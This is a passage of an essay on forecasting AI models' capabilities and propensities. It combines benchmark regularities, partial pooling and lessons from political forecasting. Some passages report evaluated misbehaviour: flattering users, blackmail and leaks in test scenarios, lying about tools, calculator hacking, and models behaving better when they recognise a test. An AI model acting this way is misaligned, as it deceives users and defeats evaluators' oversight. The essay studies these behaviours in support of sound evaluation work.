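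Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did to benchmarks what Przeworski and Teune wanted to do to countries. Their system, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), replaces a task's name with a description of what the task requires:

1. Rate the questions. Written guidelines describe 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is, on scales running from 0 to "5 and above". GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the scores they agreed on.
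2. Measure the model. Run it on the questions and plot its success rate at each level of one demand, leaving out questions on which any other demand is higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for natural science.
3. Train a predictor on that model's results. It learns to turn a question's 18 ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, into a probability of success.
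4. Have GPT-4o rate a new question, and use the predictor to estimate whether the model will answer it correctly.

The ratings also suggest why a model is likely to fail. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model is likely to fail because its second ability is too low.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models, holding back progressively larger parts of the data. The table gives averages weighted towards the more accurate models. Discrimination is on the same scale as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where guessing scores 0.5.

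| What the predictor had not seen | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A rival predictor, a language model trained on the wording of the questions, also scored 0.84 on unseen questions but dropped to 0.79 on unseen tasks and fell much further on unseen benchmarks. Describing questions by their demands therefore helps most when the questions are unfamiliar, which is when a forecast is most useful. Microsoft's publicity article *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* overstates the result by describing the system as about 88% accurate for models like GPT-4o. The paper's figure of 0.88 for GPT-4o is a discrimination score on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that came true.

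Discrimination on unseen benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to having too few questions hard enough for these models to get wrong. All the questions were text, and few required a model to act as an agent. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now about two years old. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

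ADeLe is only partly a generalist method, because it applies the same scales to every model but estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods like principal component analysis, whose components can change whenever new models are added. It also means that ADeLe can't predict anything about a model until someone has run that model on a large set of questions. Observational laws need less data from a new model, but they assume that it will resemble the old ones.

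### The same phases in different designs

That assumption is easier to accept if models with very different designs behave alike. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) essentially ran Przeworski and Teune's comparison of dissimilar systems. They trained 18 small models on the same text in the same order, with six random starting points for each of three architectures: the transformer, which most current language models use, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. They saved 73 snapshots of each model during training, 1,314 in all. Adding existing transformers with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) brought the total to 1,418.

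For every snapshot, they compared the probability that the model gave to each word in a large set of sentences with the word's overall frequency, with how often the word follows the four words before it, and with how close its meaning is to the rest of the context. The models all went through the same phases. At first their predictions increasingly followed word frequency. Frequency then mattered less and the preceding words mattered more, until the balance settled. After the first 80 of 4,000 training steps, the predictions of the three architectures had a correlation of at least 0.93.

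This regularity is impressive because the three designs process text so differently. But the Mamba and RWKV models were tiny, with at most 169 million parameters, and the phases began at different times in different models. The simple measures also explained less as training went on. They accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions at their peak, but this later fell towards half in the largest models. The pattern did not cover whatever else those models had learned, which presumably includes most of what makes them useful. The study also covered only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and developers do much of the work of shaping a model's behavior after that.

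### Capability and propensity

Nearly all this evidence concerns capability, while alignment evaluations mostly measure propensity. Regularities across systems are easier to find in capability because every developer is trying to increase it, and a more capable model is rarely worse at a task. Propensities have no such common direction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. The paper therefore replaces the usual rising curve with a hill-shaped one, where success is likely only if the propensity falls within a certain range.

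In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether safety follows capability. They gave each of a few dozen models a capability score, using the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated how closely this score matched the models' ranking on various safety benchmarks, with higher scores always meaning safer. Around half the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The title refers to the risk that a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

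| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

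The benchmarks at the top of the table test knowledge, and a model can know that lying is wrong and still lie. Those at the bottom come closer to testing how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark, but it fits their ethics results well.

A strong negative correlation is as useful to a forecaster as a positive one, though. The correlation for sycophancy is as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks in the same study (0.68). A generalist in 2024 could reasonably have predicted that more capable models would flatter their users more, although such a pattern may not last.

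*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured models' capability with two knowledge tests and compared it with their success on customer-service tasks and their conduct in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with task success. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 across 21 models, so more capable models behaved somewhat worse. That correlation shrank to −0.16 across an expanded group of 40 models, and was 0.07 among the 19 new models alone. The samples are small, so the relationship may not really have weakened, but a correlation this unstable is a poor basis for forecasting a new model's conduct. *PropensityBench* (2025) also found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and a popular ranking of general ability.

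Another result from Wang and colleagues shows that small samples can mislead, so looking for regularities across only seven models is not much better than studying one closely. Among the first seven models they tested, those better at recognising harmless activity did worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

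This doesn't rule out regularities in propensity, because capability may be the wrong variable to predict from. In the same study, models that avoided carrying out harmful tasks also tended to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for capability. Both tests measure willingness to help with something harmful, so the correlation isn't very surprising, but it shows that one measure of conduct can predict another. A cruder method is to assume that a new model will behave as others have. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average measured behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.37 with a model's own behaviour. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but once the other models' results are in, using them as a base rate takes little extra work and doesn't require questioning the new model.

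There may also be regularities in how models respond to their circumstances. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 features of a situation affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models across 11 test environments. The six strategic features and the six non-strategic ones explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. The strategic features did not become more or less influential as models grew more capable, although the team found some evidence that sensitivity to conflicts between goals increased. An evaluator can use results like these to decide which features of a test to vary, even if they don't show how often a particular new model will misbehave.

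Measuring a model's propensities directly has so far improved predictions only a little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added ratings for traits such as risk aversion to the ADeLe ratings. This raised discrimination by an average of 0.019 on unseen benchmarks and made no clear difference on familiar ones. They were predicting correct answers on ordinary tests, where capability should matter most, so traits may matter more for predicting misconduct. They also found that propensities can change easily. By default, Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking while the closely related Llama 3.3 was mildly risk-averse, and most models shifted towards the propensity the system prompt specified. A forecast of a model's propensity therefore has to specify the instructions the model will be given.

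The hardest result for generalists to explain is Wang and colleagues' finding that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had made them. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and for more than half on resisting jailbreaks. These figures are rough because they come from seven developers with only a few models each. By Przeworski and Teune's standard, the developer's effect means that some variable is still missing. That variable may be how each company trains its models after pretraining, but outsiders can seldom see enough of that process to measure it.

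## The case for combining the two, and how to set the weights

Unexplained differences between developers make it hard to fit one equation to every model. But the size of those differences helps a forecaster decide how much weight to give regularities across earlier models and how much to give close study of a new one. If earlier models all misbehaved at nearly the same rate, a new one probably will too, and a short test that suggests otherwise may be a fluke. A forecaster should rely mostly on tests of the new model when earlier models varied widely, because their average is then a poor guide.

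Partial pooling is the standard statistical method for setting the weights. It estimates one case by a weighted average of its own data and the average of similar cases. Gelman (2012), in *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings*, places it between treating all the cases as one and ignoring every case but the one in question. The discussion began with a colleague who had data on airflow in 52 buildings and wanted to predict it in others. Predicting the behavior of AI models from data on other models is a problem of the same form.

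### Partial pooling step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a new model will misbehave in real use. Earlier models did so at an average rate of 4%, and their rates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 percentage points. The new model fails 12 of 100 test trials. The evaluator can combine the 4% and the 12% as follows:

1. Work out how wrong the average could be. The new model may differ from it by as much as earlier models did, so the variance of the error, which is the standard deviation squared, is T = 0.02² = 0.0004.
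2. Work out how wrong the test could be. Part of its error is luck, which has a variance of S/n over n trials. A single trial of a model with failure rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging this over the rates of earlier models gives S = 0.04 × 0.96 − 0.0004 = 0.038, so S/n is 0.00038. The rest of the error comes from the gap between test conditions and real use. Its variance is G, which is zero for now.
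3. Find the best weight. The estimate is w × (test result) + (1 − w) × (average). If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is w²(S/n + G) + (1 − w)²T, which is smallest when w = T/(T + S/n + G).
4. Insert the numbers. Here w = 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.00038) = 0.51, and the estimate is 0.51 × 12% + 0.49 × 4% = 8.1%.

The error of this estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the average alone and 1.9 for the test alone. The earlier models count for as much as S/T = 95 extra trials with 3.8 failures. Adding these to the test's 12 failures in 100 trials gives the same estimate, (3.8 + 12)/(95 + 100) = 8.1%.

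| Spread among earlier models | Test failures | Spread of the gap between test and use | Weight on the test | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12 of 100 | 0 | 0.51 | 8.1% |
| 6 points | 12 of 100 | 0 | 0.91 | 11.3% |
| 2 points | 120 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.91 | 11.3% |
| 2 points | 120 of 1,000 | 4 points | 0.20 | 5.6% |

A wider spread among earlier models makes their average less informative, and more trials make the test more reliable. In this example, either change raises the weight on the test to 0.91.

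Partial pooling has a good record outside AI. In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 at-bats each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Moving every player's figure most of the way towards the group average cut the total squared error by about 70%. It didn't help with Roberto Clemente, who started at .400 and went on to hit .346. Pooling predicted about .290, which was too low by roughly as much as .400 was too high. Pooling can reduce error across a group and still do badly on its most extreme member, which matters to someone worried about one unusually dangerous model.

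### When more testing stops helping

Now suppose the difference between rates in real use and rates in the test has a standard deviation of 4 points. G is then 0.0016, four times T. Even with 1,000 trials, the weight on the test drops from 0.91 to 0.20 and the estimate to 5.6%. The standard deviation of the error is 1.8 points, only slightly below the 2.0 points without any test. A million trials would leave the estimate at 5.6%, because extra trials reduce only S/n, which is already tiny.

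*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) describes a forecasting method with the same limit, in which language models estimate statistical relationships before seeing much data. Asking one model repeatedly could not remove its bias, so agreement among its answers was no sign of accuracy. This problem could also affect methods such as the one in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which makes several forecasts for each question and moves their average towards an outside estimate only to the extent that they disagree. If all the forecasts share an error, they will agree and the correction will be small.

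Varying the tests helps more than repeating them. If the evaluator split the 1,000 trials among four tests whose gaps were independent, and the overall result was still 12%, the variance of the gap would fall to a quarter. The weight on the tests would rise to 0.48 and the estimate to 7.8%. But tests that look different may share a flaw. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, estimates from two companies' models had a correlation of 0.985 on one dataset, about the same as repeated estimates from a single model, so the second company's model added almost no independent evidence.

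The other remedy is to make the test more like real use, as OpenAI did by replaying users' conversations. That worked for lying about tools and failed badly for calculator hacking, so a single value of G won't suit every behaviour. Estimating G requires past test results and the rates later seen in real use, and developers hold most of the data on real use.

The worked example also assumes that the earlier models' 4% came from real use. If it came from tests, each model's own gap between tests and real use would add to the spread between models, making T too large, and any flaw common to all the tests would distort both the average and the new result. The formula also assumes that the gap is equally likely to go in either direction. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would break this assumption, and the evaluator would have to correct for the bias before averaging.

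T is often uncertain. If the evaluator has only five earlier models and calculates a standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.7 points. Over that range, the estimate from 12 failures in 100 trials goes from 6.2% to 11.2%. Gelman would use a reasonable guess at the variance even with only two groups, though he acknowledges that the method "provides no guarantees" and that the conclusions may depend on the guess.

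Finally, the new model has to be comparable with the old ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It means that, before the test, the evaluator has no reason to expect the new model to be better or worse than the others. The test result may cast doubt on that assumption. For a model from this group, 12 failures in 100 trials is nearly three standard deviations above the expected result, and 120 in 1,000 is nearly four. After either result, an evaluator should ask whether the new model belongs in the group before combining the two figures.

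### Combining methods in political science

Bruce Western brought this approach to comparative politics in a 1998 article on causal heterogeneity, the possibility that the same cause works differently in different countries. Ordinary regression on pooled data estimates one effect for all countries, while a separate regression for each country has very little data. Western's hierarchical models estimate each country's effect partly from its own history and partly from the others', and use lasting features such as institutions to predict how the effect varies.

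A hierarchical model deals with the specialists' complaint about averages that hide opposite effects. In the earlier example, where street protests endanger half of all governments and help the other half, the average effect is zero but the standard deviation across countries is ten points. The model would therefore put most of the weight on each country's own record, if that record was reasonably long. If a specialist suggested a variable that separated the two groups, the remaining spread would shrink, and data from other countries in the same group would help estimate the effect in each country.

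Evan Lieberman's nested analysis (2005) combines the two approaches by alternating between them. A researcher starts with a statistical analysis of many countries. If it fits well, the researcher studies a few countries that it predicts correctly, to check whether the supposed cause operated there. If it fits badly, the researcher also studies countries that it gets wrong, looks for a missing variable and runs the statistics again. AI evaluators could use the same procedure to decide which models are most worth an embedded evaluator's time.

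Lieberman's aim was explanation, and even for that purpose the method has had critics. Rohlfing (2008), in *What You See and What You Get*, showed that nesting can do a researcher no good, or even more harm than good. One danger is that a faulty statistical model will lead the researcher to study the wrong countries. Hertog, in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*, argues that a model of many countries can't reliably show how large an effect is in any one of them, even one whose outcome it predicts exactly. For example, a country with an unpaid army and a coup would fit a model linking the two, though falling export prices may have caused the coup. Hertog recommends testing a suspected mechanism in countries where the outcome was stronger than the model predicted.

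Jack Goldstone applied the idea to forecasting political instability. He had worked on the Political Instability Task Force, which the US government set up after analysts failed to foresee upheavals in Iran, the Philippines and the Soviet Union. The task force's model used four variables: regime type, infant mortality, severe discrimination and conflict in neighbouring states. The share of crises it flagged and the share of stable countries it cleared averaged over 80%. In *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, Goldstone (2008) proposed running the model alongside specialists' assessments of a government's finances, divisions among its elites and the potential for mass protest.

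The argument for combining two methods is that adding a weaker one to a stronger one can improve predictions if their errors are independent. Goldstone calculates that if two methods are each 80% accurate and both predict instability, they will be right 96% of the time. That is much too optimistic for rare events. Suppose crises strike 2% of countries, and each method flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Together, the methods will agree in correctly flagging 1.28% of all countries and wrongly flagging 3.92%, so a country on both lists has only about a 25% chance of a crisis, though that is still much higher than the 7.5% for a country on one method's list. The gain will be smaller if the specialist and the model rely on the same information, which is why Goldstone recommends separate teams.

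The Early Warning Project at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum uses a similar division of labour. It forecasts new mass killings, in which armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year for belonging to a particular group. Its statistical model ranks more than 160 countries. The 2025–26 ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, puts Myanmar first, followed by Chad and Sudan. The project counts the top 30 countries as high risk and calls such results "a starting point" in *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*.

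Beieler's *Complementary Approaches to Forecasting Political Events* describes a project to forecast new mass killings. These make up only 1% to 2% of the historical data, so a model that never predicted one would be right about 98% of the time. In 2014 the project's model gave even its highest-risk country no more than a 15% chance. Such estimates are enough to make a watch list but give little indication of which countries on it are closest to a mass killing. The project therefore asked a pool of forecasters to give probabilities and update them as events unfolded. In the first six months, two countries had new mass killings. The pool had promptly put both above 50% and kept nearly all the others low, though two events are too few to establish much.

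The pool later opened to the public. The Early Warning Project's *Wisdom of the Crowds Tackles Atrocity Risk* reports that 317 experts and volunteers made 7,025 forecasts about 16 countries the project had identified as high risk. The project also runs a yearly survey in which people compare countries' risks. Its *Early Warning Comparison Survey* acknowledges that nobody knows how accurate the survey is, whereas the project has tested the statistical model extensively. Without a record for both sources, the project can't calculate how much weight each deserves. Its handout for 2025–26 leaves readers to ask why the model and the experts disagree.

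### Pooling AI test results

AI evaluators have begun to use hierarchical models, so far mainly to measure capability. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, treats test results as nested, with attempts grouped by question, questions by benchmark, benchmarks by subject area, and all of these by AI model. Each estimate draws on related results, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark slightly lowers the estimate for another.

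In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, getting about 47% and 84% right respectively. With so much data, pooling hardly changed either figure, as expected from the formula for w. Pooling made more difference to the overall score. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by more than five to one. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two areas, with wide uncertainty, which more fairly reflects what two areas can show about general ability.

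A common mistake is to count repeated attempts at the same task as independent trials. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on 165 agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps using tools, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks the models either succeeded every time or failed every time, so ten attempts at such a task carry little more information than one. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the agent results better than one that did not. In the worked example, if the 100 trials were ten attempts at each of ten scenarios and the attempts almost always came out alike, the effective n would be close to 10. The weight on the test would then fall from 0.51 to about 0.10, and the estimate from 8.1% to 4.8%.

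Researchers can test whether pooling improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology, covered five tasks. It compared statistical models that treated the tasks separately with models that partially pooled them, and selected a pooled model based on how well each predicted data not used to fit it.

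*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical models remain largely absent from AI evaluation, although they gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark as the amount of data changed. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Hierarchical models help estimate the second from the first, but they don't close the gap between test and use, because users may ask for things unlike anything in the benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement suggests that future versions could use automated tests to predict the results of trials with people, which would begin to measure that gap.

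### Who belongs in the group?

Partial pooling needs a reference class, and critics object that choosing one is a judgement. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is English and has consumption. Both statistics are correct, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should live there. A study of English people with consumption would settle the matter if there were enough of them. But Smith also has an age, a job and a medical history, and a class that matched him in every respect would contain only him.

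An evaluator has the same trouble with a new AI model. Suppose that the 4% in the worked example is the average for the whole industry, while earlier models from this developer misbehaved at an average rate of 9%, also with a standard deviation of 2 points. The choice between the two classes changes the estimate as follows:

| Evidence on the new model | Estimate using the industry | Estimate using the developer |
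|---|---|---|
| 12 failures in 100 trials | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| 120 failures in 1,000 trials | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| 120 failures in 1,000 trials, with a 4-point gap | 5.6% | 9.6% |

The choice of reference class hardly matters when there is good data on the new model. But when tests are a poor guide to real use, predictions based on different classes still differ by nearly as much as they did before testing, and no amount of further testing will remove the difference. The objection is therefore most serious for the behaviours that evaluators find hardest to test realistically.

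Luettgau and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that the starting assumptions in such models are subjective. Stating the assumptions lets others criticise them. Refusing to make any is no more neutral, because it usually means treating every possible rate as equally likely, which few people believe. An evaluator can publish estimates for several reference classes, as in the table. The evaluator can also score the classes by leaving out each earlier model in turn and seeing which class best predicts its rate.

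Where the data allow it, a better answer is to treat class membership as a matter of degree. A hierarchical model can include the developer, the capability score and the training method as variables, and pull the estimate for a new AI model towards the rate they predict. The more these variables explain, the smaller T becomes, but someone has to measure them. A reader of Gelman's article asked how anyone could model charter schools, whose pupils may be more motivated than others in ways that no dataset records. Gelman suggested adding more variables or modelling how pupils came to be there, and admitted that "sometimes you just can't do much." For AI models, much of the missing information concerns training, and an embedded evaluator may be able to supply it.

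### Broken legs

Sometimes one fact about a case should outweigh any average. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts from someone's habits that they will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the person has just broken a leg. The forecaster should ignore the formula's prediction, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include a variable for them.

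Defenders of formulas reply that experts find too many exceptions like the broken leg. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula did so too often, and introduced more errors than they corrected. For example, suppose a formula's yes-or-no forecasts are right 80% of the time and an expert reverses 20 of them. If the expert chose those 20 at random, the reversals would correct about 4 errors and create about 16. The expert improves on the formula only if more than half of the reversed forecasts were wrong, though only a fifth of all the formula's forecasts are.

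A real broken leg is easy to verify, and the forecaster knows how it affects evening plans because many other people have broken their legs. The effects of most facts that impress a specialist are less well known. Suppose an evaluator discovers that training rewarded a new model for inventing search results. The discovery is alarming, but if nobody has studied other models trained in the same way, the evaluator can largely only guess how it affects the rate of lying. The evaluator could respond by changing the weights instead of replacing the forecast. If the training makes earlier models less comparable, T should be larger. Raising the standard deviation from 2 to 6 points moves the estimate from 8.1% to 11.3% and gives most of the weight to the new model's own test results.

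Goldstone proposes that the burden of proof should depend on the model's record. In the tenth of cases with the highest risk scores, roughly 90% of countries had a crisis within two years. The true rate was lower, because the sample included every crisis but only some of the stable countries. A specialist who expects stability in a country with such a high score should have to give convincing reasons to think the data are faulty. In the next two tenths, where about 30% to 60% had crises, the specialist's view should count for more.

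One of Goldstone's cases shows when a specialist might be justified in overriding a model. The model rated Thailand as stable under Thaksin Shinawatra because it used annual data, which still recorded the country as a full democracy in 2005. A specialist could have pointed to the boycotted election of April 2006 and to the army's efforts to win the king's support for a coup. These facts were a good reason to depart from the model's rating because they were newer than its data.

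The Gambia was the opposite case, a poor democracy that stayed stable although the model kept predicting instability from 1970. It stayed stable because it was outside the currency zone of its French-speaking neighbours and its government did well out of re-exports and smuggling. Someone who knew this would have been right to override the model for more than twenty years. Then Senegal closed the border in 1993, France halved the value of the regional currency in January 1994, and the Gambian army seized power that July. Goldstone concludes that a specialist who overrides the model must also ask how long the special circumstances will last.

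Goldstone chose both cases after the fact, so they don't show how often such overrides succeed. To find out, specialists would have to give a numerical forecast before each event, and someone would have to record the model's original forecast as well and score both.

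## Does knowing the case make forecasts better?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting numerical forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and spent nearly two decades scoring them. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is still the usual starting point for people who doubt that knowing a country helps in predicting it. Popular accounts of the book tend not to separate whether specialists have useful information from whether they combine it well, and a failure at either could explain the experts' disappointing scores.

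### Specialists and outsiders

Tetlock recruited 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and the economy, according to *the dismal performance* (2010). They included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. For a typical question, they rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. In one example from Jason Collins's notes on the book, the outcomes were that a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain ground at the next election. Published counts of the predictions range from about 28,000 to 82,361, probably because the larger figure includes all three ratings for each question.

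The experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields. Comparing these answers is a fair test of case knowledge because everyone used judgement and only their familiarity with the subject changed. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. According to CXO Advisory's chapter notes, specialists were even more inclined than outsiders to overpredict rare events and underrate the chance that things would stay the same.

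The outsiders still had some relevant knowledge, since someone who studies Brazil for a living probably also reads the news from Poland. Undergraduates, who knew less, did worse than the experts. So the study suggests that some knowledge of a country helps a forecaster, but that further knowledge soon stops helping. It doesn't support the common summary that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, and Tetlock has disowned that summary. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the main finding was that experts were seriously overconfident.

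Experts' style of thinking mattered more than their subject. Borrowing terms from Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many small ones "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination.

A later study found one subject where specialists did have an advantage. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked small groups for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, which nobody could fully score until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used these forecasts to compare specialists with other forecasters on two subjects: which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which would have their borders change or lose territory to secession. The table gives averages over the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts. Discrimination is the term from the breakdown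 of the Brier score, so higher is better.

| Subject and forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders: others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

Nuclear specialists were twice as good as the others at discrimination but only slightly better calibrated, as defenders of close study would expect. The specialists beat a baseline that used the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known in advance. They also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the others did, although their careers gave them a reason to exaggerate it.

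Specialist knowledge made no clear difference to forecasts about borders. One possible explanation is that a weapons programme takes years and needs equipment that specialists can recognise, whereas borders often move because of a war or collapse that nobody planned. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 4 nuclear specialists among the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among the 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) went on to declare themselves nuclear powers. The significance tests count forecasts for the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years as separate observations, which overstates the strength of the result. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they gave forecasters little time to think.

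### Analysts who had to defend their forecasts

The best record for specialists comes from the Canadian government. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. Most of the analysts had postgraduate degrees, and many had worked or travelled in the regions they covered. They gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts later judged what had happened.

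The analysts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 94% of cases. Their discrimination score was 0.94, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's book.

They were also underconfident. Events that they called likely happened even more often than they had said. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a formula that pushes a probability *f* away from 50%:

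f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

The correction changes a forecast of 75%, for example, to 92%. It cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2, though the exponent was chosen using the same forecasts. A formula can therefore improve a specialist's calibration if someone has kept a record of the specialist's past forecasts and their outcomes, but it cannot fix poor discrimination because it leaves the forecasts in the same order.

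But the analysts may have had easy questions. In one published example, an analyst gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. In another, an analyst was 90% sure that distrust would keep two parties from forming a stronger alliance. A baseline that always predicts no change would have leaned the same way on both, but Mandel and Barnes did not test one. In their reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out that 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while many of those in Tetlock's book looked ahead five years or more. Over half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0, which is perfect, or 0.01.

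*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up on 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the analysts' success. For one thing, the key judgements highlighted in reports were as accurate as the rest. This only partly answers the objection, since important questions can also be easy.

It is also unclear how much knowledge of the region improved the forecasts. Managers reviewed every forecast, colleagues commented on many of them, and the analysts had to defend their views to sceptical readers, whereas Tetlock's experts were anonymous. The closest thing to a test of case knowledge is the comparison between senior analysts, whose discrimination was 0.951, and junior analysts, whose discrimination was 0.909. Most senior analysts had spent over four years in the unit, but better forecasters may also have been more likely to stay.

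### Forecasting tournaments

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers showed how accurate people without specialist jobs could become. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament with five teams and a control group. The questions usually concerned world events between a month and a year away, and the organisers tried to exclude any whose answer was nearly certain, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports that in two years of the tournament, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events.

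Tetlock and Mellers won with volunteers whom they trained to use base rates and put in teams. They gave more weight to people with good records and grouped the top 2% together as "superforecasters". The best teams' Brier scores were similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar periods. Volunteers who knew more about politics were more accurate, but so were those who reasoned better about numbers or were more open to changing their minds. Schrodt (2017), in *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*, says prior subject expertise added only 2% to accuracy. That figure comes from a slide summarising Tetlock's project, so it is best taken as a sign that the effect was small.

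Schrodt, who builds statistical models of conflict, also estimated that superforecasters were about as accurate as the leading models, at 80% to 85%. The comparison is loose because the models ranked countries by their risk of instability, while the superforecasters answered questions on many subjects.

Many people drew the stronger conclusion from the tournament that superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, traces the figure to a comparison between an analysts' prediction market, where participants bet on outcomes, and the most accurate of many ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much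 of the 30% therefore came from how the forecasts were combined.

Even a fair contest between these groups wouldn't have tested case knowledge, because analysts chose which questions to answer. One commenter on the review suggested that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Few studies compared forecasters with real specialists. In the best one, trained forecasters and health professionals performed about equally, and in an unpublished extension of another, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

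### Judgement against formulas

In 1954, Paul Meehl, who devised the broken-leg example, compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. He required that both use the same information about each person, and that the formula be tested on people whose data had not been used to build it. Formulas almost always predicted as well as clinicians or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined the results of many such studies and found a small but consistent advantage for formulas, averaging 0.12 standard deviations.

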